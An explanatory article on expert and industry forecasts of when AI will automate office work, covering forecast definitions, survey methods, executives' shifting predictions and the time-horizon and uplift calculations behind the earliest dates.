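# When will AI automate office work? Expert forecasts from GPT-4 to the models of 2026, and how they have fared

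## What the forecasts predict and who makes them

Forecasts of office automation estimate when AI will be able to do the work that people now do at a computer, or when it will actually do that work. The AI is mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text and code and, in recent versions, to operate a computer. Since OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, company leaders, AI researchers, economists and professional forecasters have given dates from 2027 to the next century. Their forecasts cover cognitive labour, meaning work that needs no physical action beyond using a computer or talking.

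That spread comes partly from disagreement about the technology and partly from people putting dates on different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) imagine a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do the mental work that people can do) and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both predictions may be correct.

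### Four events behind one date

A sentence such as "AI will transform office work by 2030" could refer to any of these:

- Task capability: a model can do some particular task.
- Job capability: a system can do nearly all the tasks of a job, at a cost an employer would accept.
- Adoption: firms use the system in their ordinary work.
- Labour-market effect: employment or wages change.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the onset of effects on society. For office work, it helps to split capability into doing some of a job's tasks and doing the whole job, because most jobs combine many tasks and a machine can be excellent at some while the employer still needs a person for the rest. Sarma and colleagues' own report illustrates the difference, since AI models could draft it but could not yet do the whole job of the researchers responsible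 for it. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the prose in late 2025, while the researchers set the outline and checked the drafts, where they found problems including references to papers that did not exist.

Suppose an accountant keeps the books for a chain of garden centres, and by 2025 a model can match a month's bank statement against the ledger as well as she can, which is task capability. The rest of her job takes longer to automate. She rings suppliers about missing invoices, values the unsold stock, notices when a branch manager's expenses look odd, and deals with the auditor every spring. Suppose a system that can do nearly all of this, with few enough errors that checking them doesn't cancel out the saving, exists in 2029. The garden centres don't buy it that year because their software contract runs until 2031 and the directors want to know who is responsible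 if the tax return is wrong. Half of similar firms have switched by 2034. The number of accountants in work starts to fall only in 2038, because cheaper bookkeeping has meanwhile brought in thousands of small shops that never had an accountant before.

Four forecasters who had said 2025, 2029, 2034 and 2038 for "AI automates accounting" would all have been right.

Employment can also change before AI is able to do the work. If the garden centres expect the system and stop hiring trainees in 2027, employment changes two years before any system can do the job. Wages could also fall without any redundancies. So adding a standard delay to a forecast of capability does not reliably predict what will happen to jobs.

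### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

Formal forecasts mostly avoid phrases like "transform work" and use defined terms. Two of them come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round, and their definitions are these:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
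- Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The third term, AGI, is less precise. It means a system that can do most or all cognitive labour, but the exact definition differs between sources.

HLMI and FAOL are both capability dates. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to set aside work such as jury service where being human is the point. "Full automation of labour" sounds like empty offices, but the definition is compatible with every office being full. For the survey's narrower questions about single tasks, the bar for "feasible" was lower still: one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the thing within a year if it chose to. A task could pass that test before any machine had done it. (HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event,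 yet the survey's dates for them lie decades apart, a puzzle for the section on the later dates.)

One of the more careful definitions of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

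A system that did an accountant's work superbly at three times her salary would meet LEAP's cost limit but not the one for HLMI. HLMI also covers physical tasks, so a machine that could do all office work but could not wire a house would not qualify. An HLMI date is therefore likely to be somewhat late as a forecast for office work alone. Sarma and colleagues, however, use HLMI for an older and much easier standard, a machine that matches an ordinary worker in most occupations.

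### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The single year in a headline is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. An interval shows how unsure the forecaster is. For example, someone with a median of 2050 might give a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which puts half of their probability between those two years.

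Many forecasts are also conditional, which means that they hold only if something else happens. LEAP's figures from April and May 2026 are a good case to work through. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 (strictly, that most of the panel would agree that it existed). If so, the experts' median year was 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. To get the chance of AGI by a given year without the "if", multiply by 0.8:

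| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates the forecast. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are each a group's median answer, and possibly no single expert gave both.

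Forecasts described as medians can also be calculated in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the middle answer. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and averaged everyone's curves. Their date for HLMI, 2047, is when the averaged curve passes 50%. Such a curve reflects both disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty, so it tends to be wide. This one gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, assuming science continues without major disruption. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will count only slightly against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

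### Who makes the forecasts

Leaders of AI companies give the best-known dates, often in interviews and at product launches. They see new models before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Short timelines are also common among their staff. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers and staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Over half of the Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. Both figures describe what respondents thought AI could do, and someone with either view could still expect to keep their job.

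ESPAI surveys AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 of them responded in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. They know the technology, but Grace and colleagues warn that they may lack general forecasting skill. They also disagree with one another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading companies that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth.

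Economists usually forecast productivity, wages and employment, so their dates tend to be for the labour-market effects in the accountant's story. Some economists sit on LEAP's expert panel with AI scientists, policy researchers and people from industry, so a LEAP "expert" figure combines forecasts from all these groups.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. They have a reputation for caution about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The superforecasters' median was 8%, compared with 20% for specialists in AI forecasting. But they aren't more cautious on every question. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047,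 three years earlier than the experts'.

Modelling groups calculate a date from the quantities they think matter, such as how much AI already speeds up AI research. The most prominent is the AI Futures Project, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This means an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones and no AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

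How much trust each group has earned depends on its track record, which is informative only to the extent that its forecasts could be checked. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to users to decide whether the model met the definition. This informal statement may well express a sincere and informed belief, but no later event could show it to be right or wrong.

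A forecast can name a year without defining what it predicts. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report ends its 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that it comes without a definition. The omission is odd because Benaich grades his own predictions. Of the ten in the previous edition, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

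A formal forecast comes with a rule, set in advance, for judging how accurate it was. LEAP's panel estimated the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 at 80% success. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, which anyone can compare in January with the figure published by the evaluation group METR. A common rule for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.81, and someone who gave 60% scores 0.36. One such score means little, since unlikely things do happen, but scores over dozens of questions begin to separate good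 forecasters from lucky ones.

### The main models, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Forecasters have revised their dates as new models came out. These are the releases that matter most for office work, with what each added:

- GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) could draft, summarise and write short programs on request, and a person then carried the result to wherever it was needed.
- o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) worked through a problem step by step before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and code.
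- GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) brought that kind of reasoning to everyone who used ChatGPT, including people who paid nothing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025) could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, by METR's estimate.
- GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) beat professionals on GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) drawn from 44 occupations, and worked over eleven times faster, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work*.
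- GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) could search a body of code, run commands and fix its own errors, and OpenAI credited it with a part in its own creation.
- Claude Mythos, in preview (Anthropic, spring 2026), reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at the stricter 80% success rate, about double the best figure of a few weeks before.
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) could work through the same applications people use, even those with no interface for other software, so that firms needed less preparation before using it, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* explains. One of its demonstrations was a draft tax return.
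- Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) cost less than its predecessor and, in testing, helped engineers finish software migrations that had been infeasible, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).
- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, as reported by Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Early testers complained that the new models went round in unproductive loops or stopped before the task was done, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported; OpenAI's reply was that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

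## The view that most office work can be automated within a few years

People who expect AI to be able to do most office work by about 2028 base their forecast on the speed of recent progress. They think the causes of that progress are known and will last a few more years, which will be long enough for AI to reach that level. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil calls a broader version of this camp "the alarmed", meaning people who believe that AI will substitute for a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. Company leaders give much earlier dates, but mostly for what AI will be able to do. They are vaguer about jobs, and several have changed what they say about them.

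### Forecasts still open in December 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was quite likely within two to three years, according to Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei gave roughly the same window but added a condition. He expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as computing power grows) hold for another year or two.

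Amodei's better-known forecast, from May 2025, is that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) traces his later statements. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was milder, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people move into the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. (That saves every job only if customers want ten times as much. If they want three times as much, the employer needs 30% of the staff.) In June he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", but gave no date.

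*Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported the warning again in late November. Five years from then is 2031, but five years from the original interview is May 2030. The 2025 version is the one to check, because counting from each repetition would keep moving the deadline back.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has moved further. In February 2026 he predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". In June he said he had meant tasks, not whole jobs, according to Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*. On 7 December he said models would "exceed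 human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", which he thought "likely in '27, but certainly by '28" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). In ten months he had weakened "most, if not all" to "many, if not most" and pushed back his latest date by about sixteen months.

In between, Suleyman shared a much lower estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu. IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026) ("Only 5% within ten years") describes his October post, which cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI could technically automate about 20% of work but that firms will automate only about 5% within a decade. The 5% is compatible with Suleyman's own forecast because it allows for slow adoption. The 20% is harder to reconcile with his forecast, if beating people at a task is enough to automate it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* counts 62%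 of US workers as knowledge workers, and "most" of their tasks would come to over 30% of all work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. He is now reassuring about jobs, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports his view from May. In his newest interview, a podcast released on 7 December, he said "We are on the eve of the singularity" (APPSO, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜*, 2026). He was speaking of discoveries and inventions that come too fast for history to be a guide, and he gave no year.

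Elon Musk gives the shortest timeline. In 2025 he expected digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", that year or "next year for sure". At Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI could arrive within the year (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*).

Nathan Benaich's forecast of "AGI 2027" also fits this view, though he doesn't define the term. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) says the forecast will be judged in 2027, and reports that 33 of 69 forecasts since 2018 were right and another 13 partly right. Most of those were about things like takeovers, laws and research papers, so the record is a poor guide to whether this one will prove right.

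In 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said it was "near guaranteed" that models would be "capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027-2028".

| Forecaster | Claim | Made | Latest date | About |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any human at anything | 2025 | End of 2026 | Capability |
| Suleyman | Most professional computer tasks fully automated | February 2026 | August 2027 | Capability, by his later account |
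| Benaich | AGI, undefined | October 2026 | 2027 | Capability |
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses", if scaling continues | June 2026 | Mid-2028 | Capability |
| Douglas | Models able to automate any white-collar job | 2025 | End of 2028 | Capability |
| Suleyman | AI better than people at many, if not most, digital tasks | December 2026 | End of 2028 | Capability |
| Altman | AGI, probably | 2025 | January 2029 | Capability |
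| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; unemployment 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2030 | Jobs |

The forecast about jobs has the least support from the evidence so far. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, Lichtenberg reports, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often hand to Claude. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably over the following year either. If he is right, Amodei's forecast will not come true early in its window, but it still could by 2030, when the window ends.

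### Aschenbrenner's count

The best-known argument for a date around 2027 is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The series begins with a calculation that measures gains in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so that gains which multiply each other can be added.

Computing power for training the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Algorithms had improved at a similar pace, so that each year a given result needed about a third of the computing power it had needed the year before. Three times three is nearly ten. A year of both is therefore worth about one order of magnitude of what he called "effective compute". His estimates were these:

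| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Sum | 4.5–6 | 3–6 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess for the second column was about 5 orders of magnitude, or a hundred thousand times GPT-4's effective compute. He compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a bright secondary-school pupil. He argued that another jump of the same size made it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 a model could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

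He left a third kind of gain, which he called "unhobbling", out of the sum. A chatbot of 2024 had to answer at once, knew nothing about its user's employer and could not use a computer properly, so its users got less out of it than it was capable of. Unhobbling would remove those handicaps and turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on much like a new employee who works from home.

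This is a claim about capability, but Aschenbrenner also thought that the economic effect could come in a jump. Fitting a partly capable model into a business takes months of reorganisation, and by the time a firm has finished, a drop-in AI worker that needs hardly any reorganisation might be on sale. On that view, a small effect on jobs in 2026 is weak evidence about the effect in 2028.

His predictions without numbers have held up well. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, came out three months after the essays, and GPT-6 Astra now works in the same applications as an office worker. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Learning on the job seems to be further behind. One of the State of AI Report's open forecasts for 2027 is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for a customer, as a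 competent trainee would. Another is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power. Benaich evidently thinks neither has happened yet.

The numbers are harder to check. OpenAI never disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so even the starting point is an outside estimate. Lichtenberg reports Suleyman as saying that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation are already "baked into the system", but Suleyman gave no date for them. At half an order of magnitude a year, reaching that scale would take six years.

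The bottom of Aschenbrenner's range, three orders of magnitude, is also well short of another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and the step from there to "can do a researcher's job" rests on the comparison with schoolchildren. That comparison isn't a measurement, and a pupil can get steadily better at exams without learning to run an office.

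### Todd's four drivers

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His case leans less on a single sum. As Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls, the core claim was that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028:

- Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. With more text and computing power it predicts better, and it picks up knowledge on the way.
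- Reinforcement learning sets the model problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusts it so that whatever led to right answers becomes more likely.
- Longer reasoning lets the finished model write out intermediate steps, try alternatives and catch mistakes before it answers.
- Agent software puts the model in a loop with tools such as a browser and a file store, so that it can act, look at the result and act again.

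The drivers reinforce one another. Long reasoning produces good solutions that developers can use to train the next model. Small gains in reliability also matter more once a model works as an agent. If one mistake ruins a 100-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden jump to outside observers. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so their actual completion rates are higher than these figures.

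Taylor quotes an extrapolation by 80,000 Hours that models of 2028 could have "expert-level knowledge in every domain" and complete several-week projects on their own. Todd was much more cautious about the effects of such capabilities, writing that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

Reinforcement learning is the driver critics doubt most. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw", because the method scores a long chain of reasoning only by whether the final answer was right. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in autumn 2025 that he expected to need several more major changes to the algorithms and spoke of a "decade of agents". Much office work also has no final answer to check. A program can test whether the ledger balances, but deciding whether a branch manager's expenses look odd takes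 judgement. A year after Karpathy spoke, Todd found that all four drivers were still working and that his own figures had mostly been too low.

Both arguments apply only for a limited time, as Aschenbrenner and Todd acknowledge. Spending on computing cannot triple every year for long, because it would soon take up a large share of the economy. Aschenbrenner wrote "this decade or bust", and Todd likewise expected either AGI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown. If no drop-in worker has arrived by the early 2030s, the arguments give no reason to expect one in 2035.

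### Why office work would go first

The same drivers explain why people in this camp expect accountants to be affected before electricians. Office work produces the text, code and spreadsheets that models learn from, and there is no comparable archive of physical work such as fitting a socket. A model can also practise a computer task thousands of times in parallel, whereas a robot has to practise in real time and sometimes breaks things. Right after his forecast about white-collar jobs, Douglas added that AI developers still needed to "pull in the feedback loops with the real world". Companies can also get a better model to their customers overnight, but they have to build each robot.

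In September 2026, Anthropic's economists modelled the consequences for the US economy to 2030, treating each job as a bundle of tasks. In a nurse's job, for example, AI can chart a patient's vital signs and order the ward's supplies, but it can't bathe the patient. In their extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work without supervision, and knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%. Other workers' wages rise, and coders and call-centre staff may have to become electricians or nurses. Office work is automated first in the model partly because the economists left out highly capable robots.

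They also show how much has to happen between AI becoming capable of doing work and people losing their jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) likewise treats these as separate questions. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and rapid adoption by firms. In a middle scenario, AI is capable of half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet people still do most of it without AI and unemployment stays within its historical range. Some of the economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Its makers think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

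### Do the forecasters' interests discredit their dates?

Nearly everyone quoted so far gains if others believe automation will come soon. Microsoft sells the AI assistant Copilot and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Decoder notes. Benaich is an investor, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI around the time his essays appeared. Karpathy, who is not hostile to the industry, thinks the need to raise money has pushed AI leaders into making unrealistic promises about the pace of progress.

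Amodei says he warns about jobs so that governments and companies have time to adapt, and that he is not trying to be a "prophet of doom". Nobody can check his motives directly, but Anthropic's actions are some evidence of them. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company put an initial $200 million into research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and proposed taxes on AI companies. The $200 million is small next to Anthropic's income, equal to little more than a day's worth at the $65 billion a year that Todd gives for September.

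A better reply is that AI companies benefit from forecasts of impressive products, but not from forecasts of mass unemployment. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that AI executives, who used to stress disruption, had begun to stress the gains workers could share as their companies prepared to go public. If self-interest drives their forecasts, executives should predict that AI will soon be highly capable while reassuring people about jobs. Altman and Suleyman both fit that description in 2026. Amodei fits it less well, since in June he went back to warning about lasting job loss. Self-interest is therefore a reason to distrust the new reassurance about jobs at least as much as the short timelines for capability.

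Some forecasters with less commercial interest in AI also give early dates. The AI Futures Project's model is one example, and Taylor quotes the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, whose median forecast for AI that beats people at over 95% of current intellectual labour is the end of 2029. The early dates from Anthropic's staff don't count here, because they work for one of the companies in question. The outside forecasts weaken the charge of salesmanship, but less than independent ones would, because these forecasters read the same benchmark results and one another's essays. Taylor also warns of a selection effect, in which the people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who already expect AI to be impressive.

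## How the earliest dates are calculated

The AI Futures Project publishes its model and the numbers that go into it, so anyone can redo the calculation with different numbers. The group forecasts office work indirectly. It first estimates when AI will take over programming at the leading AI companies, then how much faster those companies will improve their models as a result, and then when a model will be able to do everything else that people do at a computer. Nearly all the data concern programming and AI research, so the date for other office work, such as accounting, depends mostly on what happens in programming.

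### METR's time horizon

For its first step the group long relied on METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results from over a hundred software tasks. The procedure, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, goes like this:

1. Skilled people do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
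3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people needed.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

A twelve-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model itself may finish them much faster. These are METR's estimates for three models:

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
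|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

GPT-5's figures come from an older set of tasks, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Claude Mythos followed in the spring, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate.

Opus 4.6 has a horizon of twelve hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. The same curve gives about 18 minutes at 90%. An employer who can't check every result will care more about the shorter figures.

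METR first estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since picked up. A forum post from early 2026, also called *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the horizon is growing tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending and companies can no longer scale it up so quickly.

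By late 2026 METR needed harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, presents results from a new set that includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

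### From a time horizon to a date

To get a date, the group has to choose the horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give the inputs they were using in April. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required horizon was one year at 80% success, down from three years because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 months, while Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months.

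A simplified version of the calculation shows which inputs matter. A working year is about 2,000 hours. Opus 4.6 started from 1 hour and 10 minutes in February 2026, so the horizon has to grow about 1,700-fold, which takes 10.7 doublings. A requirement of three years adds another 1.6. The dates then depend on how long the doublings take:

| Pace of growth | One working year needed | Three working years needed |
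|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 7 months | May 2032 | April 2033 |
| A doubling every 4 months | September 2029 | March 2030 |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | May 2028 | July 2028 |

Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, close to the bottom row and more than a year earlier than a steady four-month pace would give. The full AI Futures Model is more elaborate than this table. The group uses the horizon to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then simulates how quickly companies will reach that amount with AI helping along the way. But in both the table and the full model, an early date requires growth that speeds up.

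In the bottom row, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Their total never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite by June 2029. This is less absurd than it sounds, because at some point longer tasks may stop requiring new skills. Someone who can run a two-year project, for example, can usually run a four-year one. The date therefore depends largely on the assumption about acceleration. In the December 2025 version of the model, changing that one assumption could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

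Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of capability, including METR's time horizon. The best fit was a pair of straight trends, with the change between them apparently due to reasoning models such as o1. This looks more like a single speedup than like doubling times that keep getting shorter, though the data cover too short a period to rule out continued shortening.

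These dates also depend heavily on the current doubling time. After Claude Mythos beat the trend in the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reran the AI Futures Model with a doubling time of one month, which gave a forecast of January 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The post called that pace unlikely to last.

Readers had raised similar objections to the group's earlier model, which was used for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its chart of time horizons included an accelerating curve. In a forum thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one reader pointed out that the curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while the newly released GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. The reader did not expect a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon to appear that year, and none did. GPT-5.2 reached 55 minutes in December, less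 than a quarter of what the curve showed.

The AI 2027 team defended the acceleration by arguing that horizons had already been doubling about every four months in 2024 and 2025, that each doubling might be easier than the last, and that AI would speed up research well before it could replace programmers. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland lengthened his dates "noticeably but not greatly" in May 2025 and added an analysis of how much the acceleration mattered. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a larger revision, putting full automation of coding three to five years later than before. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, evidence from Anthropic suggested that this correction had gone too far.

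### The August 2026 method

By August the group had concluded that time horizons were a poor basis for forecasting a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

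Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so only the part above one is AI's contribution. The calculation needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians were these:

- Uplift is now 2x, so AI's contribution is 2 − 1 = 1.
- The contribution doubles every 5 months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x, a contribution of 20 − 1 = 19.

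Getting from 1 to 19 takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, or from August 2026 to May 2028. Uplift would be 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. Most of the increase would come in the last year, so a modest uplift today is compatible with an early date.

In general, the number of months equals the doubling time multiplied by log2 of (needed uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1). Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

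| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.1x | 5 months | 20x | October 2029 |

The uplift needed is the most speculative of the three numbers, but it affects the date least. Using the full model's figure of 32x in the median case delays the date by only four months. This low sensitivity is an advantage over using time horizons. The present uplift matters more, especially when it is small, because each halving of AI's contribution adds five months.

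The present uplift is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04x as a rough lower limit, from a METR trial with developers that METR (2026) thinks probably understated the effect. The upper figure came from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported an average of 4x with Claude Mythos. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research.

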